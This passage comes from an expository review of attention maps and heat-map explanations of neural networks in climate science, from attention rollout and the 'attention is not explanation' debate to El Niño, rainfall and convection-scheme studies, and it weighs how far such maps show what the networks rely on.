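The Pacific dominates a map of the weights, at 0.7, but it supplies only about a quarter of the update of 2.9, while the Indian Ocean supplies more than two thirds. The weights also don't show whether a region raises or lowers the update. If the Pacific's value were −1, it would lower the update, but its weight would still be 0.7.

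A single map of weights also leaves out much of the rest of the network. Each layer has several *heads*, which compute separate weights, and later steps may amplify one head's result and suppress another's. After the first layer, each token already contains information from other tokens, so a large weight on the "Pacific" token may reflect information that came from the Indian Ocean. A *residual connection* adds each layer's result to what the token already contained, so information about Seattle can reach the forecast without passing through attention. Between attention steps, a small ordinary network transforms the contents of each token.

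### Attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed *attention rollout* to account for the mixing and the residual connections. Let $A^{(\ell)}$ be the matrix of weights in layer $\ell$, averaged over the heads, and let $I$ be the identity matrix, which stands for a token keeping its own contents. For $L$ layers, rollout computes

$$R = \hat A^{(L)} \cdots \hat A^{(2)} \hat A^{(1)}, \qquad \hat A^{(\ell)} = \tfrac12\big(A^{(\ell)} + I\big).$$

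The entry $R_{ij}$ is the share of token $i$'s final contents that the method traces back to input location $j$.

Suppose the Seattle weights above belong to the second of two layers. In the first layer, the Pacific token puts 80% of its weight on the Indian Ocean token and 20% on itself, and the other two tokens put all their weight on themselves. After averaging with $I$, the Pacific token is 60% Pacific and 40% Indian Ocean. In the second layer, Seattle's averaged weights are 0.55 on itself, 0.35 on the Pacific token and 0.10 on the Indian Ocean token. Rollout therefore gives the Pacific $0.35 \times 0.6 = 0.21$ and the Indian Ocean $0.10 + 0.35 \times 0.4 = 0.24$, which reverses their order in the second layer's weights.

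Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer transformer that predicts whether the missing verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. They blanked out each word in turn and recorded the effect on the prediction. The rank correlation between these effects and the final layer's raw attention weights averaged 0.29, and it rose to 0.71 when they used rollout instead of the raw weights. The correlation between rollout and gradients was 0.54 on this task but only 0.13 on a pretrained model that classifies sentence sentiment.

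Rollout still ignores the values. It also assumes an equal split between attention and the residual connection, although a real layer may change a token a great deal or hardly at all. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) notes that rollout also doesn't account for which output the user is asking about. A weather model would have the same rollout map for tomorrow's rain in Seattle as for tomorrow's wind.

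*Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (Biccari, Huang and Zuazua, 2026) describes a subtler problem: multiplying many matrices of this kind can make all the rows of $R$ alike. In transformers that predict people's age from metabolic measurements, the rows became more alike with depth. If this happened in a climate network, the maps for Seattle and Paris could be almost identical whatever drives the weather in each city. Biccari and colleagues use rollout to study how attention spreads information and advise against treating it as a faithful attribution.

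### The dispute in language research

Most of the evidence on whether attention explains predictions comes from networks that classify text. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, studied mainly recurrent networks, an older design that reads text in order, with one attention layer on top. They first compared the attention weights with gradients and with the effect of deleting each word. For film reviews, the rank correlations were about 0.37 with gradients and 0.30 with deletion, and for newsgroup posts both were close to 0.1. When the network processed each word separately before the attention layer, the correlation with gradients for film reviews rose to about 0.65, which suggests that mixing information between words caused much of the disagreement.

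They then changed only the attention weights in the trained networks. Shuffling the weights at random often made little difference to the prediction. They also searched for weights that were as different as possible from the originals but changed the prediction by no more than 0.01. For one negative film review, the original weights emphasised the word "waste" and the new ones emphasised "was", and the prediction stayed the same. The main exception was patients with diabetes, whose records contain a few words that strongly indicate the disease. Changing the weights did change the prediction for these patients.

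In the Seattle example, for instance, weights of 0.06 for the Pacific, 0.12 for the Indian Ocean and 0.82 for Seattle also give an update of $0.06 + 1.2 + 1.64 = 2.9$.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but objected to the altered weights. Jain and Wallace had chosen these weights separately for each text and independently of the part of the network that computes weights, so perhaps no trained network would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four other tests.

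First, they trained networks whose attention weights were all equal. On news articles these scored 0.960 out of 1, against 0.964 with learned attention, so the learned weights could explain little about performance there. On diabetes the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706. Next, they trained eight networks from different random starts to measure how much the attention weights varied. For patients without diabetes, the weights varied so much that the altered weights no longer looked unusual.

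In the third test, Wiegreffe and Pinter transplanted the learned weights into a simpler network that processes each word in isolation. On the diabetes task, this network scored 0.404 with equal weights, 0.699 with weights it learned itself and 0.753 with the transplanted ones. The original weights therefore contained information about which words matter. Finally, they trained whole networks to copy the original predictions while making the attention weights as different as possible from the originals. They succeeded, although the differences were less extreme than Jain and Wallace's, and the new weights usually performed poorly when transplanted into the simpler network.

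Jain and Wallace have the better argument about whether an attention map is faithful to one network. If a prediction stays the same when someone changes the attention weights, it did not depend on those particular weights, even if the network would never have produced the alternative. Wiegreffe and Pinter's last test matters more for inferring something about the world from a network. Their imitators, like the three rain networks, reach the same predictions in a different way, so the attention of any one of them is a weak guide to what produced the data.

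Later work has mostly used attention as one part of an explanation. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) removes the part of the weights that has no effect on the update, so that different weights with the same result become identical. Both sets of Seattle weights reduce to about 0.43, 0.17 and 0.40. The answer is now unique, but it still ranks the Pacific first, even though the Pacific contributes the least of the three with these weights. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) uses the weights within a Shapley calculation and states that they do not directly determine contributions to the output. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, the transformer version of layer-wise relevance propagation also traces the prediction back through the steps between attention layers.

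Reviews from 2026 are no more favourable to raw attention weights. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), on medical images, calls them a partial view of how information flows. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes experiments from 2019 in which researchers removed whole attention heads. Heads that put large weights on neighbouring words were among the least important, while some heads with smaller weights were essential for unusual inputs. The review concludes that inspecting attention without intervening cannot establish causality inside a network. *AtMan* (2023) intervenes by altering the attention and recording how the output changes.

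### Attention maps of the atmosphere

Lessig, Luise and colleagues (2023) present attention maps for AtmoRep, a transformer model of the atmosphere with 3.5 billion parameters. The model learned from the ERA5 reanalysis by filling in hidden patches of a regional block of weather, typically 36 hours long and 1,800 by 3,600 km across. They show maps for a large wave travelling through the atmosphere and for Hurricane Katrina on 26 August 2005, and describe them as "well aligned with physically relevant features". They judged this by looking at the maps, and did not alter the attention or the weather in the highlighted areas to test whether the forecast depended on either.

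It is also unclear what the maps show. According to the caption, they average the attention over all keys, and the supplement defines an attention map as the scores before the softmax. Taken literally, the maps show an average that has no effect on the attention weights. Adding 5 to all three scores in the Seattle example raises their average by 5, but the weights stay at 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 because every exponential is multiplied by the same factor. Averaging the weights themselves over the keys would produce a uniform map, because each token's weights add up to 1. The wording may be loose. An average over queries would at least be informative about the attention, since it would show how much attention each location receives from the rest of the region.

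Even then, the match with Katrina would be weak evidence. The maps are for vorticity, the local rotation of the air, and a hurricane is so strong a feature in a vorticity field that a network with random weights might highlight it too. Researchers could test how much of the match comes from training by scrambling AtmoRep's weights and redrawing the maps, as in the randomization test that Bommer and colleagues used for other explanation methods.

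### Wildfires and rivers

In *TeleViT1.0*, Prapas, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2025) went further by comparing rollout with a second explanation method and with networks given fewer inputs. TeleViT predicts which parts of a region will burn, up to four months ahead. It receives 25 tokens of detailed local data, 72 tokens of coarse global data and 100 tokens for the previous ten months of ten climate indices, such as the El Niño index.

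In the rollout maps, local tokens got the largest weights, global tokens got less, and index tokens generally got the least, at both short and long range. Prapas and colleagues infer that the network relies mainly on local data and uses the rest of the globe only as coarse context. They also trained separate networks without some of the inputs. The table gives the scores for 2019, where 1 is perfect.

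| Inputs | Current 8-day period | About four months ahead |
|---|---|---|
| How often each place burned at that time of year | 0.572 | 0.572 |
| Local data | 0.617 | 0.582 |
| Local data and indices | 0.622 | 0.585 |
| Local and global data | 0.623 | 0.603 |
| All three | 0.630 | 0.602 |

When forecasting four months ahead, the local network beats the historical frequencies by only 0.011. Adding global data nearly triples that margin, yet the global tokens still have small weights. The discrepancy may arise partly because the comparison uses the average weight per token. If each local token had twice the weight of a global one, the 72 global tokens would still have more total weight than the 25 local ones.

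The integrated gradients score each variable separately, which attention weights cannot do because each token combines many variables. Among the global variables, solar radiation scored highest. Prapas and colleagues suggest that the network gets the season from the global data. If so, their contribution to the forecast may have little to do with teleconnections. A simple test would be to replace the global maps with the date.

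Prapas and colleagues warn against inferring a physical mechanism when the map for fires in southern Africa includes East Asia or the Arctic Oscillation, and they conclude that the network ignored known teleconnections. The retrained networks do test whether the inputs are useful. But nobody altered the attention or perturbed the inputs of the trained network, so the rollout map itself remains untested.

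Xia, Yue and colleagues (2025) interpret attention weights more boldly in *AI-Driven Reinvention of Hydrological Modeling for Accurate Predictions and Interpretation*. Their network, HydroTrace, estimates the flow of a river on the Tibetan Plateau, and they treat its monthly attention weights as the influence of glaciers, snow and rain. The weight on glacial runoff is about 0.085 in December and 0.024 in July, when the weight on daily rainfall reaches 0.12. They conclude that meltwater sustains the river in winter.

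However, the weights are shares of the network's attention, so they don't measure each source's share of the water. When the monsoon raises the weight on rain, other weights have to fall, even if the glaciers are releasing more water, as they normally do in summer. Xia and colleagues also fitted the network they interpreted to all three years of data. An earlier version fitted without data from 2017 explained about 68% of the variation in that year's flow at the same site, compared with 98% in the years it was fitted to.

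### El Niño and built-in teleconnections

Several groups now use transformers to predict El Niño. *Towards Long-Range ENSO Prediction with an Explainable Deep Learning Model* (2025) cites a self-attention network that Zhou and Zhang published in 2023. *ResoNet* (2023) combines a transformer with a convolutional network and reports that it "pays more attention" to signals outside the equatorial Pacific at longer range. The phrase is misleading because the finding comes from integrated gradients for ten El Niño years, not from attention weights. The paper attributes the shift to combining the two designs. Comparing the maps with those of a purely convolutional network would test that explanation, but testing whether the forecast responds to the distant signals would require altering the input.

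Other designers build teleconnections into the attention. Lyu, Zhang and Liu (2025), in *Physics-Informed Teleconnection-Aware Transformer for Global Subseasonal-to-Seasonal Forecasting*, add a term to every score in their model, TelePiT:

$$\tilde s_{ij} = s_{ij} + \lambda\,b_j, \qquad b_j = \frac{q^{\text{tel}} \cdot k_j}{\sqrt d}.$$

The extra query $q^{\text{tel}}$ is a mixture of stored patterns meant to represent teleconnections such as the North Atlantic Oscillation, and $\lambda$, set to 0.2, controls their influence. Designers can supply the patterns by hand. If they do, an attention map that shows the North Atlantic Oscillation only reflects what they put in. The same would apply if attention were restricted to links that scientists already consider causal, as Prapas and colleagues suggest for future work.

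In their experiments, Lyu and colleagues let the network learn the patterns from data. Finding a known teleconnection in those patterns would then be more interesting, but the model's design makes this difficult. TelePiT averages the weather around each circle of latitude before it computes attention, so its tokens are latitudes. The Indian Ocean and the tropical Atlantic share tokens, and the attention cannot single out either. The term $b_j$ is also the same for every receiving token $i$, so it shifts every latitude's attention towards the same sources and cannot by itself link a particular pair.

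Lyu and colleagues tested the term by removing it. In forecasts five to six weeks ahead, the error in the height of the 500 hPa pressure surface, a standard measure of large-scale weather, rose from 47.8 to 50.4 metres. The term therefore helps the forecast, but almost any extra global signal might do the same, so neither this result nor the term's name shows that it represents a teleconnection.

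### What an attention map can support

An attention map records exactly how much weight one head in one layer gave to each token for a given input. It can help an engineer notice, for example, that a head always draws on tokens at the edge of the map, or suggest a region for a climate scientist to investigate. It cannot establish that the forecast depended on a heavily weighted region, because the values and later layers may cancel that region's contribution. It also cannot rule out that the forecast depended on a region with a small weight. An attention-based design does not make the learned dependencies physical either, as Swin Transformer's poor gradients in the convection test showed.

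Stronger claims about the network require an intervention, and some interventions take little computation. Researchers can replace an attention head's weights with equal ones and rerun the forecast. If the forecast doesn't change, that head's map explains nothing about it, even if the map resembles a hurricane. If the forecast does change, researchers can replace the weather in the highlighted region with realistic weather from another day, then do the same in a region with low attention weights and compare the effects.

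## Heat maps that agree with known climate patterns

The main evidence for the best-known heat maps in climate science is usually that they match patterns climate scientists already know. Researchers treat a match as a sign that the network has learned something physical, but this is weaker evidence than an intervention. A match is stronger evidence when the map could easily have failed to match.

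### El Niño and western North America

Much of this work dates from 2019 to 2021, when climate scientists were still finding out whether explanation methods worked on their data. Toms and colleagues chose problems with known answers. In the simpler one, a small network classified monthly maps of sea-surface temperature anomalies as El Niño or La Niña, and it classified all 168 test months correctly. The heat maps, made with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), highlighted the tropical Pacific, and the highlighted area shifted east or west with the warm water.

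This match was almost guaranteed. Toms and colleagues labelled each month using the Niño 3.4 index, and the input included the box of the central Pacific that the index measures. A network that averaged only that box would get nearly every month right. The experiment is therefore a reasonable test of LRP, but it could not have revealed anything new about El Niño. The linear method got only 81.5% of months right, which is weak evidence for Toms and colleagues' suggestion that El Niño's pattern is nonlinear, because averaging the box is a linear calculation.

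The map also gave some relevance to the North Pacific, where temperatures tend to vary with El Niño. The labels don't depend on the North Pacific, so if the map is faithful, the network was using it as a proxy for El Niño. Toms and colleagues encouraged this during training by penalising large weights so that the network would rely on more grid points.

In the harder problem, a network had to predict whether a place near the west coast of North America would be warmer or colder than normal over a 60-day period. Toms and colleagues varied the date of the ocean map they gave the network, from 180 days before the period to 60 days after it. The heat maps highlighted the tropical Pacific when the ocean maps were earlier, and mainly the North Pacific when they were from the same time or 60 days later. Toms and colleagues concluded that the North Pacific is the main influence on temperatures at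 the time.

Other research supports that conclusion, but the heat map can't establish it. The North Pacific was also highlighted when the ocean map came from two months after the weather, too late to have affected it. The later ocean map may resemble the earlier one because the ocean changes slowly, or the same winds may have warmed both land and sea. A network could use the North Pacific equally well in either case.

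### Guessing the year from a temperature map

Barnes, Toms and colleagues (2020), in *Indicator patterns of forced change learned by an artificial neural network*, trained a neural network to predict the year from a map of annual temperatures. The training maps came from simulations of 1920 to 2099 by 29 climate models. Given observed maps from 1956 to 2018, each of 21 retrained networks put the years in nearly the right order, with a correlation above 0.9 between predicted and actual years.

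The heat maps highlighted the North Atlantic in the 20th and early 21st centuries and the Southern Ocean increasingly after that. They gave little relevance to the Arctic, although it warms faster than anywhere else. A short calculation shows why that is reasonable. Let $t$ be how far global warming has progressed, from 0 to 1, and let the temperature anomaly in region $i$ be

$$x_i = s_i\,t + \varepsilon_i,$$

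where $s_i$ is the region's total warming and $\varepsilon_i$ is natural variability with standard deviation $\sigma_i$. If the variability is independent between regions, the best linear estimate of $t$ weights each region in proportion to $s_i/\sigma_i^2$. Once the warming is complete, the region's average contribution to the estimate is therefore proportional to $(s_i/\sigma_i)^2$.

Suppose one region warms by 3 °C but varies naturally by 2 °C, while a patch of ocean warms by only 1 °C and varies by 0.25 °C. Their contributions to the score are in the ratio 2.25 to 16, so the ocean gets 88% of it, although it warms a third as much. A region can thus help identify the year because its temperature otherwise varies little. This makes it a good indicator of warming, even if it doesn't cause the warming and isn't strongly affected by it.

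Barnes and colleagues' network seems to have worked roughly this way. The northern Arabian Sea, where natural variability is small, became more relevant as the century went on. Eastern China was most relevant around 2000, when its average temperature had hardly changed. Barnes and colleagues attribute this to *aerosols*, fine particles from pollution that cooled the region while most of the world warmed. A map with a relatively cool eastern China probably comes from that period. To date the 1997 map, the network did not use that year's very large El Niño, which would have been little help.

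Barnes and colleagues also calculated signal-to-noise maps from the simulations without a network, and these highlighted many of the same regions. This is good evidence that the heat maps show indicators. But the heat maps for temperature all came from a single network. The 21 retrained networks agreed on the order of the years, but that doesn't show that they relied on the same regions.

In *Detecting climate signals using explainable AI with single-forcing large ensembles*, Labe and Barnes (2021) had a better way to study causes, using three sets of simulations from one climate model. Greenhouse gases and aerosols both changed over time in the first set. Greenhouse gases stayed at their 1920 level in the second, and industrial aerosols stayed at their 1920 level in the third. Labe and Barnes trained a network on each set and compared the heat maps. The North Atlantic, the Southern Ocean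 and Southeast Asia were important to the networks' predictions, especially before the early 21st century.

Holding aerosols fixed is an intervention on the climate model, not on the network. The causal evidence comes from the simulations, which can show that aerosols affect temperatures over the North Atlantic in that model. The heat map shows whether the resulting temperature difference helps a network identify the year.

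A network can predict well even when its training simulations are unrealistic. The network that best ordered the observed years was trained on simulations that held aerosols at their 1920 level, although real aerosols changed a great deal. The climate model may respond too strongly to aerosols, or its errors may happen to matter less for estimating a map's year when aerosols are fixed.

The North Atlantic appears again in a 2024 study described in Labe's *Research on Climate Signals and Explainable AI*, where it and Central Africa helped a network distinguish between future emissions scenarios. This makes the North Atlantic a fairly dependable indicator in climate models. But because the networks learned from simulations, its usefulness could still partly reflect an error that the models share.

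### Forecasting El Niño

*Deep learning for multi-year ENSO forecasts* (Ham, Kim and Luo, 2019) describes a convolutional network that predicts the Niño 3.4 index up to 23 months ahead. ENSO, the El Niño–Southern Oscillation, is the cycle that includes El Niño and La Niña. The network's input is three months of global maps of sea-surface temperature and of heat in the upper 300 metres of the ocean. It was trained on simulations from 21 climate models and then on a reanalysis of 1871 to 1973. For 1984 to 2017, its forecasts had a correlation above 0.5 with the observed index up to 17 months ahead. At 17 months, the correlation for a leading physics-based system was 0.37.

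Ham and colleagues then drew a heat map for the large El Niño of 1997–98, which the network had predicted from conditions 18 months earlier. The map highlighted the tropical western Pacific, the Indian Ocean and the subtropical Atlantic. For each region, they cited a mechanism from earlier research. Cool water in the southwestern Indian Ocean, for example, can set off changes that lead to westerly winds over the western Pacific, which favour El Niño.

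The heat map supports less of this account than it seems to. Ham and colleagues calculated it from the last convolutional layer, which divides the world into a grid of 18 by 6 cells, each about 20 degrees wide. By that layer, the network has mixed all three months and both kinds of ocean data. The map can show that something around the Indian Ocean raised the forecast, but not that it was cool surface water. That detail comes from checking ocean conditions at the time.

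The scores also don't add up to the forecast. Each neuron in the next layer adds the contributions from all the cells and applies $\tanh$, which levels off at 1 and −1, to the total. The heat map applies $\tanh$ to each cell separately. If one cell contributes 3 and another −2, the neuron's output is $\tanh(1) \approx 0.76$, but the cells' scores are about 1.00 and −0.96, which almost cancel.

Another network predicted whether an El Niño would be centred in the central or the eastern Pacific. To find what leads to each type, Ham and colleagues examined the two events with the highest heat map scores in each ocean basin. They found possible, previously unreported precursors of central Pacific El Niños in the South Pacific and the Indian Ocean. These are hypotheses because they rest on only two events per basin, and Ham and colleagues call for more work on the mechanisms.

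They also found cooling in the tropical North Atlantic and noted that it agreed with previous studies, including a 2013 paper led by Ham. Ham therefore helped produce both the map and some of the research it agreed with. Zhang and colleagues also dispute that this cooling helps to cause El Niño.

According to *Entropic learning enables skilful forecasts of ENSO phase* (2025), a convolutional network developed since 2019 by Patil and others makes skilful El Niño forecasts up to 20 months ahead. In March 2025, it joined the IRI plume, a regularly published collection of forecasts from different models.

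The recent study *Towards Long-Range ENSO Prediction with an Explainable Deep Learning Model* introduced CTEFNet, a network that forecasts El Niño. Chen and colleagues later examined its gradients, which match the textbook sequence of El Niño's development in unusual detail. Eleven months before the peak, and before the Bjerknes feedback appears, heat stored in the western Pacific raises the forecast, as the theory of El Niño's "recharge" phase predicts.

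A match in the order of events is less likely to happen by chance than a match in one region. The statistical test behind the maps provides weaker evidence, because it checks only whether one network responds consistently across 11 El Niños.

### Human influence on daily rainfall

The most convincing of these studies offers evidence beyond its heat map. In *Anthropogenic fingerprints in daily precipitation revealed by deep learning*, Ham, Kim and colleagues (2023) trained a convolutional network on 80 runs of the climate model CESM2 to estimate the year's global average temperature from a map of a single day's rainfall. With observed rainfall from 1980 to 2020, the network's yearly estimates had a correlation of 0.88 with the real temperatures, compared with about 0.35 for a linear method. From the mid-2010s, the network's estimates for more than half of all days were above the range of natural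 variability.

To find out what in the rainfall had changed, Ham and colleagues split it into slow and fast variations and ran the trained network on each separately. Only fluctuations lasting less than ten days produced the upward trend. They then used occlusion, setting seven-by-seven blocks of grid boxes to zero, to find where these fluctuations mattered. The main areas were the tropical eastern Pacific, northern South America and the storm tracks of the middle latitudes. SHAP and integrated gradients highlighted the same places.

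In these areas, unusually wet days and unusually dry days both raised the estimated temperature. This suggested that rainfall there has become more variable from day to day. Ham and colleagues checked this without the network by calculating the standard deviation of observed rainfall, which had risen by more than natural variability would explain. Rain gauges also showed that variability rose in the eastern United States, which lies in one of the highlighted areas, but had no organised trend in the western United States, which lies outside them.

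The resemblance between the heat map and the map of rising variability is weaker evidence than it may look, because the network's weights were fixed and any trend in the occlusion scores between 1980 and 2020 had to come from the rainfall data. But the claim about variability no longer depends on the heat map, because researchers can test it with rain gauge measurements.

There was also a physical reason to expect it. Over periods longer than a day, rain depends mainly on how fast the air rises and how moist it is, so that

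$$\sigma(P) \approx \frac{\sigma(\omega)\,q}{g},$$

where $\sigma(P)$ is the variability of rainfall, $\sigma(\omega)$ is the variability of vertical motion, $q$ is the average moisture near the surface and $g$ is gravity. Warmer air can hold more moisture, so the same rising and sinking produces larger swings in rainfall. Climate models had already projected such an increase, but nobody had tested whether it was detectable in observations.

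Even here, the heat map shows where the network uses rainfall as an indicator of temperature. Physically, the warming changes the rain, so a high score over the eastern Pacific doesn't mean that rainfall there warms the planet. The argument that people caused the change depends on the simulations and the physics of moisture.

### A North Atlantic network that used only nearby water

In Xu, Luo and colleagues (2021), in *Feature Importance in a Deep Learning Climate Emulator*, the heat maps did not show what experts expected. The emulator was a convolutional network trained on 800 years of simulated North Atlantic sea-surface temperatures from CESM2. It received 36 monthly maps and predicted the map one, six or nine months after the last of them. Xu and colleagues report three findings:

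- The prediction for any place depended almost entirely on a small area around it.
- At longer lead times, older maps became more important.
- The importance of older maps declined in nearly the same way everywhere.

Integrated gradients, SHAP and a related method, DeepLIFT, gave almost identical maps. To check them, Xu and colleagues blanked out a small patch of the input and reran the network. The prediction changed only in and around the patch, so the explanation was probably faithful, and the network did not use distant water.

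Xu and colleagues draw two different conclusions from this. In the abstract, they write that the findings suggest "a negligible role for remote teleconnections" at the scales they studied, a claim about the climate. In the body, they call the result "contradictory with domain knowledge" and propose changing the network so that distant regions can have more influence. The second conclusion is much better supported, because the experiment's design could have produced all three findings.

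The main reason is the way they prepared the data. To remove the seasons, they replaced each month's temperature with a twelve-month moving average. If $m_t$ is the anomaly in month $t$ and $x_t$ is the average of the twelve months ending with $t$, the target at a lead of $L$ months is

$$x_{t+L} = x_t + \frac{1}{12}\sum_{j=1}^{L}\big(m_{t+j} - m_{t+j-12}\big).$$

When $L$ is small, the last input therefore already contains most of the target. Even if each month's temperature were unrelated to every other month's, the two averages would have a correlation of $1 - L/12$.

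| Lead time | Months shared by the last input and the target | Correlation if the months were pure noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 11 | 0.92 |
| 6 months | 6 | 0.50 |
| 9 months | 3 | 0.25 |

Only the target's own location shares these months with it, so the averaging makes local temperatures especially useful to a network. Ocean temperatures also naturally persist for months, which strengthens the effect. No distant region has a comparable advantage, even if it influences the target.

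The same formula could explain why older maps matter more at longer leads. To get from $x_t$ to $x_{t+L}$, the network has to subtract the months that drop out of the average, and it can estimate them only by comparing older inputs. The number of months that drop out rises from one at a one-month lead to nine at a nine-month lead. We would also expect the decline to be similar everywhere, because a convolutional network applies the same filters at every location.

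The region and the network's design also limited what the heat maps could show. The input covered only the North Atlantic, so no heat map could have highlighted the central Pacific, where El Niño develops. The filter sizes that Xu and colleagues list imply that a prediction can depend only on points within about 45 grid boxes. Blanking out a patch beyond that distance would have no effect, regardless of what the network had learned. This limit doesn't explain why the network ignored points 20 or 30 boxes away, but the averaging might.

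Other work suggests that the distance over which a network can combine information can matter. Nielsen, Iosifidis and Karstoft (2022), in *Forecasting large-scale circulation regimes using deformable convolutional neural networks*, predicted which of four weather patterns would prevail over the North Atlantic and Europe. They compared an ordinary convolutional network with a deformable one, whose filters can draw on points farther apart. Five days ahead, the ordinary network was right 52.3% of the time and the deformable one 53.3%. At fifteen days, they were right 31.9% and 35.2% of the time, compared with 32.4% for always predicting the usual pattern for the time of year. The deformable network's advantage may have other causes, and the task is different, but a network that combines only nearby points is poorly suited to ruling out distant influences.

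A fairer test of teleconnections would leave at least twelve months between the last input and the target, so that the two share no data. It would also compare networks trained with and without the tropical Pacific.

### Agreement with expectation as evidence

The studies differ in how much they did besides comparing a map with what experts expected.

| Study | Was the pattern expected? | Did other methods or networks give the same map? | Intervention or outside check |
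|---|---|---|---|
| Toms and colleagues | Yes, by design | Regression agreed at longer leads | None |
| Barnes and colleagues | Partly; some regions explained afterwards | Signal-to-noise maps partly agreed | None for the heat maps |
| Labe and Barnes | Partly, from earlier work | Compared networks trained on three sets of simulations | Gases or aerosols held fixed in the climate model |
| Ham and colleagues, El Niño | Mostly, from earlier research | Not shown in the main analysis | None in the main analysis |
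| *Towards Long-Range ENSO Prediction with an Explainable Deep Learning Model* | Mostly, from earlier research | One network | Chen and colleagues later disturbed the inputs |
| Ham and colleagues, rainfall | In general terms, from climate models | Three methods agreed | Filtered inputs, direct rainfall statistics and rain gauges |
| Xu and colleagues | No, contrary to expectation | Three methods agreed | Patch of input blanked out |

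Agreement with known climate patterns can reasonably count as evidence that a network has learned physical processes, because much of what climate scientists expect comes from theory, observations and experiments independent of the network. If a network relied on an accidental correlation in its training data, its map would often look strange, and the North Atlantic case shows that maps can come out wrong.

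Known climate patterns are usually strong correlations too. El Niño dominates the year-to-year variability of the tropical Pacific, so a network that learned only correlations would probably highlight it. In the study by Toms and colleagues, a simple regression picked out the same region at longer lead times. Agreement with a known pattern therefore helps show whether a network learned physical processes or just correlations only where the two should produce different heat maps.

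An explanation found after seeing a heat map is also much weaker evidence than a prediction made beforehand, because researchers can use known climate patterns to explain many different maps. Barnes and colleagues attributed the Arctic's low relevance to its large natural variability, and they were probably right. But if the map had highlighted the Arctic, the region's rapid warming would have been an equally natural explanation. Teleconnections allow even more explanations. Nielsen and colleagues describe existing ones as "rife", and a researcher can probably find a published link to El Niño for a highlighted patch of almost any tropical ocean.

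Publishing only the best-looking map weakens the evidence further. Suppose a physically correct network has a 90% chance of producing a map that looks right, and a network relying on a proxy has a 30% chance. One good-looking map then multiplies the odds in favour of the correct network by 3. Now suppose the researchers try five independent settings and publish the best-looking map. The proxy network has a chance of $1 - 0.7^5 \approx 83\%$ of producing at least one map that looks right, and the correct network is almost certain to, so the published map multiplies the odds by only about 1.2.

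The appearance of a heat map sometimes influences which network researchers choose, though nobody knows how often. Barnes and colleagues write that they chose training settings that gave both "high accuracies and interpretable patterns". This was sensible, because in a linear version of their task, the most accurate fit gave neighbouring points large weights of opposite sign, which made the map almost impossible to interpret. Penalising large weights produced a smooth map but somewhat reduced accuracy. For the neural network, the penalty improved accuracy on new simulations, and they report that their conclusions held under other settings. Still, some of the smoothness that makes such a map look physical comes from the penalty.

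Researchers also tend to investigate surprising maps more carefully than expected ones. Xu and colleagues examined their network's design because an expert disagreed with its map. If the map had shown a familiar teleconnection, they would have had less reason to look, even though the moving averages would have been just as much of a problem.

Researchers can reduce these risks with little extra work. Before training, they can write down which regions should matter and which should not. They can then publish the maps from every retrained network, including the ones that look wrong. The rain gauges provided a similar check, because the change had to appear in the eastern United States but not in the western United States.

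## Explanations that exposed non-causal correlations

Unlike an El Niño forecast, which has no effect on the ocean, a neural convection scheme coupled to a climate model affects its own inputs, because the heating and drying it predicts change the temperature and humidity it receives at the next step. This feedback is absent during training. The network learns from a stored simulation in which the convection has already happened, so the data include its results, such as falling rain and moist air high above the storms. A network can use these results to detect that convection is under way, but in the coupled model they don't exist until the network has predicted the convection that produces them.

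Suppose that moisture near the surface, $M$, drives convection, so that the correct amount is $C = M$. Each step's convection then sets the humidity of the upper air, $U$, at the next step. As long as $M$ changes slowly, the stored data have $U = M$, and every network of the form

$$\hat C = (1-r)\,M + r\,U$$

fits them perfectly. In a coupled run the prediction $\hat C$ becomes the next $U$, so any error in $U$ is multiplied by $r$ at every step.

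| Reliance on $U$ | An error of 0.01 in $U$ after ten steps | Predicted convection if $M = 3$ and the upper air starts dry |
|---|---|---|
| $r = 0$ | 0 | 3 at once |
| $r = 0.5$ | 0.00001 | 1.5, 2.25, 2.6, approaching 3 |
| $r = 1$ | 0.01 | 0 for ever |
| $r = 2$ | 10.24 | −3, −9, −21, running away |

The network with $r = 2$ ruins the simulation, and the one with $r = 1$ can't start a storm. The one with $r = 0.5$ recovers, even though half of its prediction depends on an effect of convection. A coupled run can therefore expose a confusion of cause and effect but can't rule one out. Coupled runs also crash for other reasons, so an explanation is best supported when it accounts for the specific way the run fails.

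### Humidity above the storms

Brenowitz and Bretherton (2019), in *Spatially Extended Tests of a Neural Network Parametrization Trained by Coarse-graining*, trained a network to predict the heating and moistening of each column of air from the column's temperature and humidity at every height, the sea-surface temperature and the sunlight. The training data came from 80 days of a simulation of an ocean-covered planet, averaged into boxes 160 km wide. The simulation's 4 km grid was fine enough to produce storms without a convection scheme.

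The network ran stably in a single column whose surroundings followed the stored simulation. When it was coupled to a coarse version of the atmospheric model, so that the winds could respond, very wet storms the size of single grid boxes formed near the tropics and the run crashed within days.

To find out why, they calculated the gradient of every output with respect to every input for the average column at the equator. They compared these gradients with responses that Kuang had published in 2018, obtained by altering the forcing of a cloud model and recording how the convection changed. In Kuang's results, the heating at a given height depended mostly on the air below, as expected, because convection starts low and grows upwards. But the network's heating and drying at all heights depended strongly on humidity near 200 millibars, about 12 km up. One extra gram of water per kilogram of air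 there made the network dry every lower level by more than 10 grams per kilogram per day.

Air at that height is moist largely because storms have just carried water up to it. The moisture lasts only about three hours, which was also the interval between the stored snapshots, so in the data it rose and fell almost in step with the rain. Brenowitz and Bretherton describe how this correlation could cause the crash. A little extra moisture aloft makes the network predict more rain and heating. The heated air rises faster and carries up more moisture, and the network then predicts still more rain, much like the toy network with $r = 2$.

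They then retrained the network without humidity from the 450-millibar level up (roughly 6 km) or temperature from the 225-millibar level up (roughly 11 km). The new network ran for up to 100 days without crashing, and its sensitivities were about ten times smaller and mostly closer to Kuang's. But within ten days, the tropical overturning circulation weakened to about half its proper strength.

This is better evidence than a match between a heat map and an expert's expectations, because Kuang's responses came from interventions on simulated clouds. Removing the suspect inputs also changed the outcome of the coupled run. But the fix removed both humidity and temperature, and also set the network's predictions at those heights to zero before a final bias correction, so the successful run can't show which of these changes mattered.

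### From gradients to waves

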